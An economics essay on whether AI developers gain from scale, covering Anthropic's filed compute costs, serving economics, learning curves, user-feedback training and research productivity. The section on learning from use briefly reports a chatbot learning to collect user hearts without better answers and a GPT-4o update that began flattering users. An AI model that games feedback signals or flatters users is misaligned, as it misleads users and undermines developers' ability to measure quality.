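Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it filed to list its shares on the stock market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion. In the first half of 2025, they had cost $2.334 billion and revenue was $1.163 billion. Revenue grew 14-fold in a year while compute and infrastructure costs nearly quadrupled, so these costs fell from $2.01 to $0.55 per dollar of revenue.

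Staff costs also fell relative to revenue. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that personnel spending rose from $489 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.711 billion a year later, but fell from about 35 cents per dollar of revenue to 10 cents. We would expect both declines if a large part of a developer's costs does not depend on its sales.

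The quarterly figures are less favourable. The table combines those in Sacra and Dina, with first-quarter compute worked out by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Compute spending rose by about 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by about 80 cents between the second and third. With an unchanged fixed cost, a constant marginal cost and steady prices, the two figures would be the same. Compute spending rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third, even though revenue grew by almost half.

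Anthropic mainly blamed the price of computing capacity. It bought $5.0 billion of compute that quarter under short-term commitments, which, according to the filing, "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term capacity cost about 50 percent more, that premium alone would account for nearly all of the fall from $2.08 to $1.72. The price cuts mattered less, since without them the ratio would still have fallen to about $1.78. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term contracts, and Dina cites TechCrunch's judgement that the dip was probably temporary. Still, if a developer grows faster than its suppliers can build, its marginal cost may rise just when it should be gaining from its size.

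### How much of the spending is fixed

The compute figures in Anthropic's accounts combine research, training and serving customers, so the ratio of revenue to compute does not establish a gross margin, as Sacra points out. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the company does not disclose how much it pays each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though more than 40 percent of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. This makes it harder for outsiders to work out which of Anthropic's costs rise with sales.

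Serving costs rise with use because every token takes chip time and electricity. Charges based on use made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. An AI agent that reads files, edits them and runs tests may call the model many times in one task, so serving costs can rise even when the number of customers stays the same.

The table compares Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic with figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from those two companies' listing documents. The last column treats research and development (R&D) compute as fixed and inference compute as proportional to output.

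| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D compute per dollar of revenue | Fall in compute cost per unit if output doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | $4,100 million | $2,700 million | $0.91 | 30 percent |
| MiniMax, nine months | $142 million | $38 million | $2.68 | 39 percent |
| Z.ai, six months | $183 million | $9 million | $6.78 | 48 percent |

The largest of the three companies spends by far the least on research per dollar of revenue, which supports the fixed-cost view. But it also has the least to gain from further growth, because a larger share of its compute already goes to customers. There is also no sign that its size makes serving cheaper. Inference compute took 60 cents of each dollar of revenue at Anthropic, 72 cents at MiniMax and 33 cents at Z.ai. A comparison of three companies with different products and prices cannot show whether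 the view is correct. The last column also assumes that R&D spending stays the same while output doubles, which Sutton's argument gives us reason to doubt.

OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025 but spent more per dollar of revenue, which goes against the fixed-cost view. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cite press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for that year, which gave revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic imply about $2.16. OpenAI may have chosen to spend more on research, and it also serves a very large number of people who use ChatGPT for free.

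### Capacity paid for in advance

Whether a cost is fixed also depends on the period. A developer can use fewer chips tomorrow if customers ask fewer questions, but it may still have to pay for the chips it has reserved. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, about half of it before the end of 2030. Sacra puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion. The company's compute and infrastructure expense ran at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter.

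Anthropic has committed to buying billions of dollars of compute, but much of its revenue does not come from long-term contracts. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) warns that these commitments could put great pressure on its margins if demand slows. A high fixed cost magnifies losses as well as gains. In the earlier example, if a developer's sales fall from 40 billion units to 10 billion, its average cost rises from $1.25 to $2. If it has also reserved chips for 40 billion units, part of the per-unit cost c becomes fixed too, and average cost rises even more.

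Some of the commitments are flexible. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) classifies $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements as conditional or terminable. It also describes two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, that either side can end at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Short-term capacity costs more, so a developer that is confident of selling the output can lower its unit cost by committing for years. A large, well-financed developer may find it easier than a small one to bear the risk that the output doesn't sell.

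### Serving many requests at once

Serving itself has some economies of scale. A language model usually produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which can take much longer than the arithmetic for a single request. If several requests are waiting, the chips can read the weights once and apply them to all the requests together, which engineers call batching.

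Suppose that reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds and that the arithmetic, which happens at the same time, takes 0.1 milliseconds per request. A single request then uses 20 milliseconds of chip time per token. With 10 requests in the batch, this falls to 2 milliseconds, with 100 to 0.2, and with 200 to 0.1. With 200 requests, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, so each further request adds another 0.1 milliseconds and the chip time per token stops falling.

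Reading the weights is like a small fixed cost that recurs with every round of tokens. Unlike the cost of training, it gives larger developers no further advantage beyond a definite size. A developer with 200,000 simultaneous requests needs 1,000 such groups of chips, and each is no more efficient than the single group of a developer with 200. In practice the savings may end sooner, because the chips must also store a record of each conversation, and long conversations can fill the memory before the batch is large enough. Models that use only some of their weights for each token need larger batches, since the requests are spread over different parts of the model, but a company with many thousands of simultaneous users can probably still fill them.

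Demand is also steadier, relative to its average, for a larger developer. If requests arrive independently, their number typically varies by about the square root of the average, which is 10 percent of an average of 100 but 1 percent of an average of 10,000. The larger developer can therefore keep a smaller share of its chips in reserve. Further growth saves little more, and pooling does not remove the peak when customers in the same time zone start work. Developers can fill the quiet hours with less urgent tasks, and Anthropic offers a discount to customers who do not need an immediate answer.

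A large developer can also afford software that makes all of its chips more productive. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to distribute its workloads over several types of chip from different suppliers, which the company says took years of significant investment. Like the method in the earlier example that got 10 percent more work out of every chip, such software repays its cost much sooner for a large developer. But a small developer can instead rent capacity from a cloud company that pools the demand of many customers. If the cloud market is competitive, much of the saving will reach the small developer through lower prices.

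## The view that producing more makes a producer better

Spreading a fixed cost helps a large producer only while its output stays high, but experience may help it for longer. People who build the same thing again and again find quicker ways to do it, so a producer's costs may depend on its total past output as well as this year's. If lower costs attract more customers, and more customers bring more experience, an early lead could keep growing.

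### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what determines the cost of airplanes. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, describes how Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt the "20 percent learning curve": each time the total number of planes built doubles, the inputs needed for one plane fall by 20 percent. Economists now write Wright's law as

c(Q) = c1·Q^(-b)

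where Q is the number of units made so far, c1 is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(-b). A learning rate of 20 percent means that b is about 0.32.

If the first unit costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. The 1,024th costs about $107,000. The first 20 percent saving took one extra unit, and the tenth took 512. A factory with steady output therefore improves more and more slowly. If it makes 1,000 units every year, its cumulative output doubles by the end of the second year, again by the end of the fourth, and again by the end of the eighth.

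According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's hypothesis was about the average labour cost of all the planes built so far, while most later work applies the law to the latest unit. Both versions give the same learning rate once a producer has made many units, but when the exponent b is 0.32, the latest unit costs about a third less than the average.

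The law describes a pattern without explaining it. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. Benkard writes that most of the learning in shipyards and aircraft plants comes from workers repeating their tasks. In chemical plants and chip factories, it comes mainly from engineers making continual small adjustments to the process.

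### Arrow's theory of growth

Economists at first made little use of this idea in explaining why whole economies grow. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recounts that Solow and others treated technological progress as something that simply happened over time. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, made it depend on experience instead. One of his examples was the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by nearly 2 percent a year, or about a third in all, over 15 years without new investment.

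Arrow measured experience by cumulative gross investment, which is roughly the number of machines ever built. Each new machine uses what its makers learned from earlier ones and needs less labour to run. As in Romer's 1986 model, the economy as a whole therefore has increasing returns.

In Arrow's theory, no firm gains a lead over the others, because every firm can use what any firm has learned. Later economists therefore separated learning that stays inside a firm from learning that reaches its competitors. Irwin and Klenow (1994) explain in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that only the first kind works like an economy of scale for the firm.

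### Two producers on the same curve

Take two firms, Large and Small, that make the same product and learn only from their own output. Both have a learning rate of 20 percent and the same first-unit cost. Large has always had three quarters of the market and Small one quarter, so Large has made three times as many units. The first-unit cost cancels out when we compare them:

cost of Large ÷ cost of Small = 3^(-0.32) ≈ 0.70

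Large's costs are about 30 percent lower than Small's. If both firms double their cumulative output, each firm's costs fall by 20 percent and the ratio does not change. The gap in dollars shrinks. If Small's cost falls from $100 to $80, Large's falls from $70 to $56, and the difference falls from $30 to $24.

Large needs a growing share of the market to widen its lead in relative terms. In the table, Large starts with 300,000 units and Small with 100,000, and together they make another 800,000.

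| How the firms divide the next 800,000 units | Large's total | Small's total | Large's cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent to Large | 1,020,000 | 180,000 | 43 percent |
| 75 percent to Large, as before | 900,000 | 300,000 | 30 percent |
| Half to each | 700,000 | 500,000 | 10 percent |

Large could try to bring about the first outcome by passing its savings on to customers. It might even sell below its current cost for a while, since each unit it makes now lowers the cost of later units. Irwin and Klenow show that this can be profitable early in a product's life. But Small can do the same if its investors are willing to cover the losses while it gains experience.

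Selling cheaply to gain experience is also risky. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, competing fiercely with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. The price rarely exceeded even the marginal cost of a plane, and according to Benkard the programme lost several billion dollars in total.

### Liberty ships and the role of equipment

The best-known case of learning by doing is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The labour hours per ship fell steeply as the yards built more. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to what workers and organisations had learned from production.

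But the yards had also been adding equipment. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used better investment records from the National Archives and found that estimates of the learning rate were sensitive to them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, summarise the result as showing that earlier work had largely overestimated learning, and that labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital. With the production function used earlier, in which capital has an exponent of one third, tripling the equipment per worker raises output per worker by 44 percent even without any learning.

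Thompson also found evidence that part of the measured gain came at the expense of quality. A yard that saves hours by making worse welds has not really become more productive.

Management seems to have mattered as well. A 1945 study that Lafond and colleagues cite found that the rate of cost reduction differed more between yards than between types of ship within the same yard. So two producers with equal experience may not have learned the same amount from it, and the ratio of 0.70 depends on the assumption that they did.

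### How Lockheed lost its experience

Wright's law gives a plane built ten years ago the same weight as one built last month. Labour records for each L-1011 suggest that this can be badly wrong. The hours needed per plane fell until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about one sixth as many as the first. Benkard estimated a learning rate of 30 percent for these planes. Then the hours began to rise, although the company was more experienced than ever by Wright's measure.

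Output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. When orders fell, Lockheed laid off workers, and it often could not rehire them when orders recovered. A union agreement also let senior workers move into vacant jobs or displace junior colleagues, so a single opening could put as many as ten people into new positions. Benkard considered other explanations, including a strike in 1977, and found they did not fit the timing.

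To allow for organisational forgetting, he let experience shrink a little every month. If E is experience and q is the number of planes completed in a month, then

experience this month = 0.96 × E last month + q last month

He estimated the figure of 0.96 from the data. It means that 61 percent of the experience a firm has at the start of a year remains at the end. With this change, and an allowance for the introduction of a new model, the equation fitted both the fall in hours and the later rise.

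Forgetting changes the comparison between Large and Small. At a steady rate of production, experience stops growing once the 4 percent lost each month equals the month's output, which happens when experience equals 25 months of production. Experience would level off at about 88 planes for a company making 42 a year and about 8 for one making 4 a year, no matter how many the company had built before. A producer with three times its rival's current output would keep an advantage, but a long history would help little. A newcomer that matched an established firm's steady output would have 39 percent of its experience after one year and 62 percent after two. Without forgetting, a newcomer facing a firm that had already produced for ten years would have only one sixth of its experience after two years.

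Forgetting is probably slower in other industries. Linda Argote and colleagues had found forgetting in the wartime shipyards, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary sources and estimated much lower rates, which may well be zero. Aircraft workers may spend weeks on a single assembly and rarely repeat some tasks, so they have more opportunity to forget than people on a fast production line.

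Experience can also lose value when the product changes. In 1978, Lockheed introduced a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. It built this version in the same plants as the others, but Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the production tasks overlapped. He regards this as an upper limit on how much would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

### Memory chips and learning from rivals

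Chip makers learn mainly by reducing waste. As much as 90 percent of output may be defective early in the life of a new chip, and this can fall below 10 percent with experience. Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips, using quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price and the firm's market share, assuming that firms compete by choosing how much to produce. They found that learning rates averaged 20 percent.

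They also estimated that each additional chip a firm made added about three times as much to its experience as one made by a rival, whether the rival was in the same country or abroad. A firm can still gain more experience from its rivals in total, because together they may make many more chips. A firm with a tenth of all output has rivals that make nine chips for every one it makes. If each of those counts for 0.3 of one of its own, rivals contribute 2.7 times as much to its experience as its own production does.

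With the same weight of 0.3, Large's experience rises from 300,000 units to 330,000, and Small's rises from 100,000 to 190,000. Large's cost advantage falls from 30 percent to 16 percent, even though its market share has not changed.

Experience with the previous chip made an important difference in only two of the seven generations. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven firms without experience entered the market and five existing producers left it. Product cycles lasted three to five years, so a leader had to rebuild most of its advantage with each new generation.

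Contract chipmakers may carry over more of what they learn. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used confidential industry data for 2004 to 2019 to estimate a learning rate of around 22 percent. They found that a factory learned separately about each product, but that experience with one technology helped with others in the same factory. Learning also passed between countries, and their estimates of the learning effects were much smaller when they left this out.

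They suggest that customers and suppliers that deal with several chipmakers carry knowledge from one to another. These flows often depend on a decision to cooperate, so a leading firm or its government can restrict them. A producer's lead may therefore last longer under export controls and secrecy than under open collaboration.

### Experience or the passage of time

All of these estimates face the problem that costs may fall for reasons unrelated to a producer's experience, such as better materials from other industries. To see how misleading this can be, imagine a product whose cost falls by 10 percent a year solely because of outside inventions, while its cumulative output grows by 40 percent a year. Over time, cost and output will trace out a perfect experience curve with

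b = ln(1/0.9) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 0.31

That is a learning rate of almost 20 percent, even though nobody in the industry has learned anything from production. Causation may also run the other way. If a product becomes cheaper for a reason other than learning, people buy more of it, and cumulative output rises.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well different rules would have forecast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they made a forecast from the data up to some past year and compared it with what happened. Wright's law did best, but a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output, did nearly as well. They found that the two rules gave similar forecasts because production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology.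 *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

Even sophisticated estimates can be unstable for this reason. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to their equations, the average learning rate hardly changed, but the rate fell from 18.4 percent to 1.3 percent for 1-megabit chips and rose from 18.7 percent to 31.5 percent for 4-megabit chips.

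War production helps separate the effect of output on costs from the effect of costs on output, because the armed forces ordered what they needed for the battlefield, not what had become cheap. Output also rose very fast and then fell. Ford's output of one model of armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped dramatically by the next spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. If the savings had come from economies of scale, they would have disappeared when orders fell.

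Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of American records from the war and estimated the effects of experience and time together. The table shows the learning rates implied by their main estimates, and the cost advantage each rate would give a firm with three times its rival's cumulative output.

| Wartime records | Learning rate | Advantage from three times the output | Part of the cost decline explained by time |
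|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14 percent | 21 percent | 33 percent |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4 percent | 6 percent | 60 percent |
| War Department contract prices | 7 percent | 11 percent | 54 percent |

They conclude that experience and time explain roughly equal parts of the decline. The estimate for contract prices is statistically weak, and the results varied widely between products. The first row counts only labour, so some of the learning it shows may again be the effect of new equipment. Still, this is better evidence than an ordinary experience curve, and it suggests that the textbook advantage of 30 percent is too high for many products. Learning by doing in the strict sense may account for even less, because the estimates include anything that grows along with production, such as research on the manufacturing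 process.

### What an AI developer learns from use

An AI developer can learn from its output in several ways. Its engineers find ways to serve each request with less chip time. Its researchers see what people ask for, which may differ a lot from what they expected. Users reveal faults that testing missed, and their reactions can become training data for the next model.

Cheaper service looks most like Wright's original case, but falling prices are poor evidence of learning by doing. At a learning rate of 20 percent, OpenAI's price cut of 92 percent in less than 20 months would have required cumulative output to double more than 11 times, or grow about 2,500-fold. Better chips, smaller models, new algorithms and thinner profit margins probably account for much of the cut.

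In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported more direct evidence on training with user feedback. Its model that suggests a programmer's next edit was handling more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trained it on whether programmers accepted or rejected the suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Part of this gain came from learning when to suggest nothing, which would be hard to teach without users' reactions.

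For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a chatbot to give answers that users were likely to mark with a heart. In a live comparison, the number of hearts rose by 28 percent. The researchers also found that a model could learn to collect hearts without giving better answers.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. User ratings are a less reliable measure of improvement than the hours an aircraft worker takes to finish a wing, because a user who likes an answer may be mistaken about its quality.

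### Whether more users keep helping

None of these three cases shows how the benefit changes with the number of users, since each compares one version of a model with another. Statistics suggests that the benefit of each additional user shrinks. If a developer wants to know which of two answers people prefer, 10,000 ratings give a margin of error of about one percentage point. Reducing it to a tenth of a point takes a million ratings, and most decisions do not need that precision. More ratings also do not correct a bias that users share, so if users prefer flattery, a larger developer only measures that preference more precisely.

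Volume matters more for finding rare faults. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations appears about 100 times a day for a developer with 100 million daily conversations and once a day for one with 1 million, so both can find it within a week. A fault that occurs once in a billion appears every 10 days for the larger developer and every 1,000 days for the smaller one, which may well have replaced the model by then. The larger developer can therefore make its product more reliable in ways that the smaller one cannot, though each further fault it discovers affects fewer conversations. The extra reliability may hardly matter for a chatbot, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that controls payments or machinery.

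The industry's history is also evidence against a very strong effect from usage data. ChatGPT gave OpenAI far more users than its rivals had, yet many laboratories overtook GPT-4, including the newly founded xAI. Open-weight models have also stayed close behind the best closed ones, even though their developers get no usage data from copies that people run on their own computers. If usage data were decisive, entrants with few users should have found it much harder to catch up. The data may still have given OpenAI a better product in ways that leaderboards do not measure, such as a more convenient interface.

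A developer often cannot train its models on customers' data. OpenAI and Anthropic have told business customers that they do not train on business data by default, so serving those customers may not directly improve the models. The companies' engineers can still learn from complaints and records of failed requests.

What a developer learns may be less likely to fade than Lockheed's experience was, because a lesson stored in a model's weights is not lost when staff leave. But some lessons lose value with a new generation of models, as they do with a new generation of memory chips. A list of the old model's mistakes loses much of its value when the new model no longer makes them, while difficult tasks that users brought to the old model remain useful for testing and training the new one.

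## The view that ideas are getting harder to find

A larger enterprise gets more than proportional returns only if its size brings it better ideas, and better ideas may take more and more effort to find. In many fields, the same percentage improvement now takes far more people and money than it used to. If this holds generally, it limits what an enterprise can gain from size but does not eliminate the gain.

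### More researchers without faster growth

In Romer's 1990 model, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. With A for the stock of ideas, R for research effort and δ (delta) for a constant, the increase in A per year is

dA/dt = δ·R·A

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δR. A country that doubled its researchers would therefore permanently double its growth rate, perhaps from 2 percent a year to 4. If two enterprises each relied only on their own discoveries, the one with more researchers would multiply its lead without limit.

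Romer reasoned that an engineer today may have no more education than one a century ago, but can draw on everything other people have discovered since. He did not insist on the equation, and called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

Jones objected in 1995 that the equation does not fit the twentieth century. *Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress website, quotes his figures. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly 1 million in 1987, but growth did not increase anywhere near fivefold. The essay also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who calculated that the economy would now be growing by about 50 percent a year if growth had kept pace with a 25-fold rise in researchers since 1930.

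### The idea production function

Jones proposed a more general idea production function:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how the number of new ideas changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.75, they find only 68 percent more, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work or because the most talented people were already researchers. λ could exceed 1 if researchers help each other enough.

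The exponent β (beta) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Dividing by A again gives

growth rate of A = δ·R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero and λ is 1, this is Romer's equation. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next advance of the same percentage harder. Past discoveries may help researchers discover more than their predecessors did, which Jones compares to standing on their shoulders, or they may leave less to discover, which he compares to fishing in a pond where each catch leaves fewer fish.

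These images correspond to values of β below and above 1. Suppose the level of technology, A, doubles. If β is 0.2, each researcher adds 74 percent more to A per year, but the percentage improvement per researcher falls by 13 percent because A is twice as large. If β is 3.4, each researcher adds 81 percent less, and the percentage improvement per researcher falls by 91 percent.

β might be positive for several reasons. People probably find the most obvious ideas first. A new drug is worth selling only if it improves on the best existing one, so every success raises the standard for the next. Researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and working in larger teams.

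To see how much technology a given research effort brings in the long run, suppose that A grows at a constant rate. Then R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or r. If r is 0.5, each doubling of research effort eventually raises technology by half a doubling, or 41 percent. When effort grows steadily, cumulative effort doubles as often as annual effort, so r is also the number of doublings of technology per doubling of cumulative effort.

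### Measuring research productivity

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. In a working paper of the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain that they calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated men.

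For example, suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year when such people earn $100,000, which gives it 1,000 effective researchers, and its technology improves by 10 percent a year. Later it spends $400 million a year when they earn $200,000, which gives it 2,000 effective researchers. If its technology still improves by 10 percent a year, its research productivity has halved.

One of their cases is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth was steady from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. That figure depends on which spending counts as research on transistors, and other reasonable definitions give increases ranging from 8-fold to 26-fold.

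Crop yields show a similar pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on American farms roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better corn seed grew 23-fold, while its productivity fell by a factor of 52, or by a factor of 12 if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. On this broader measure, however, research productivity for cotton rose slightly.

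In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. Each cancer-related trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006. Research productivity had increased between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so ideas in a field may become easier to find before they become harder to find.

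They also examined publicly traded American companies, using sales growth as one measure of new ideas. Among the 469 firms they could follow over three decades, research effort nearly quadrupled and research productivity fell by a factor of 9. Only about 12 percent of these firms became more productive at research. This evidence is weaker than the case studies because a company's sales growth usually slows as it matures, even if its researchers aren't running out of ideas.

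New fields could in principle make up for the decline within each old one, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole American economy. There they measured ideas by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort had grown 23-fold and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

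### Why chips have the lowest β

If λ is 1, we can find β by dividing the annual decline in research productivity by the annual growth of the technology. For Moore's law, research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while the number of transistors grew by 35 percent, so β is 0.2. The table gives several estimates from the 2017 working paper. The crop figures use the broader definition of research. The last two columns follow from r = 1/β.

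| Technology | Years for research productivity to halve | β | r | Technology after research effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 32 times |
| Sales of listed firms | 6 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.88 times |
| Whole economy | 13 | 3.4 | 0.29 | 1.23 times |
| Wheat yields | 21 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 1.21 times |
| Soybean yields | 16 | 3.8 | 0.26 | 1.20 times |
| Corn yields | 11 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 1.17 times |

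Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have by far the lowest β. Each doubling of transistors made further progress only slightly harder, but the technology advanced so quickly that there were more than 20 doublings. Better chips were valuable enough to the rest of the economy to justify an ever larger research effort.

r also depends on the unit of measurement. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count, then 32 times the transistors make it 5.7 times as useful, and r is 2.5 rather than 5. Likewise, anyone estimating r for AI software would have to specify whether it refers to the compute a model needs or to the value of its work.

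Uncertainty about λ matters less because it barely changes λ/β. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75, the annual fall in the economy's research productivity shrank from 5.3 percent to 4.1 percent. That implies a β of about 2.6 instead of 3.4, but λ/β stays close to 0.29. The data show how much technology came from a given amount of research, which determines the ratio even if we cannot tell duplicated work from harder problems.

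### How much of the gain from size remains

We can combine Jones's equation with Romer's replication argument. Let X again stand for an enterprise's rival inputs, and suppose that it always devotes the same share of them to research. Its research effort is then proportional to X. According to Jones (2023), in *How I Work and Other Random Points*, a set of lecture slides, the long-run level of ideas is proportional to R^(1/β) if λ is 1. With any λ, it is proportional to R^r, and therefore to X^r. Output is proportional to the level of ideas times the inputs that use them:

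output is proportional to X^r × X = X^(1+r)

Returns to scale are increasing whenever r is above zero. With the economy's r of 0.29, doubling X eventually multiplies output by 2^1.29, or about 2.45, which is 23 percent more than without new ideas. If two enterprises could each use only their own discoveries, one 100 times the size of the other would have ideas about 3.9 times as good and produce nearly 390 times as much.

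The extra 23 percent takes a long time to appear. In the next table, an enterprise's research effort grows by 5.1 percent a year, which is just enough to improve its technology by 1.5 percent a year when β is 3.4 and λ is 1. The enterprise then doubles all its inputs at once, and they keep growing at the old rate.

| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of ideas | Ideas compared with no doubling | Output compared with no doubling |
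|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 percent | 1.00 times | 2.00 times |
| 10 | 2.1 percent | 1.10 times | 2.21 times |
| 20 | 1.8 percent | 1.16 times | 2.31 times |
| 50 | 1.6 percent | 1.21 times | 2.42 times |
| 100 | 1.5 percent | 1.23 times | 2.45 times |

The growth rate doubles at first, but as ideas accumulate, new ones become harder to find and growth returns to its old rate, though the enterprise keeps its higher level of output. With Romer's equation, growth would have stayed at 3 percent, and after a century the enterprise would have had ideas 4.5 times as good as without the doubling. A technology with a smaller β would gain more, but its growth would take longer to return to its old rate at any given pace of progress.

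Jones applies the same reasoning to the world's unused talent. If more people in poor countries, and more women everywhere, had the chance to become researchers, global research effort might triple. With an exponent of one third, close to the 0.29 above, incomes would eventually be about 40 percent higher. Growth would be faster for perhaps a century, but not permanently.

To keep growing faster than others, an enterprise would have to expand its research faster than others indefinitely. American income per person has grown 2 percent a year since the 1950s, and Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of that. Much of the rest came from changes that must eventually end, such as longer education and a rising share of people working in research. A company faces the same limit, since the share of its budget that goes to research cannot rise above 100 percent.

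β need not stay the same in the future. Jones sketches several possible shapes for the idea production function, including one where new general-purpose technologies bring waves of easier discovery and another where ideas run out. Estimates of r for AI software, where the main question is whether progress can sustain itself, come from different data covering a much shorter period.

### What counts as one idea

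The results of the case studies depend on how much progress counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea improves a technology by a constant percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that an idea might add a fixed number of transistors to a chip. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. By that measure, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

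Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of inconsistency. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life added instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has risen along a fairly straight line. But they use percentages for crop yields, which also rose along fairly straight lines. Guzey and colleagues think it more reasonable to assume that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. On that assumption, medical research became slightly more productive between 1975 and 2006.

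DeLong raised a similar doubt in a 2017 note for Equitable Growth. He accepted that progress is becoming harder by the paper's measure, but asked why that measure should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues had partly conceded the point. They call their definition of an idea a convenient one and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose the benchmark to test the assumption, made in most recent growth models, that a constant number of researchers can produce constant percentage growth.

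The criticism applies more to the title than to the use of these results for returns to scale. For Moore's law, each researcher adds many more transistors than before (the 64,000-fold rise) but a smaller percentage (the 18-fold fall), and a β of 0.2 implies both. Percentages are also the relevant measure for comparing enterprises, because a method that gets 10 percent more work out of every chip is worth the same 10 percent whether the chips are old or new. The medical results are less certain, since even the direction of change depends on the definition.

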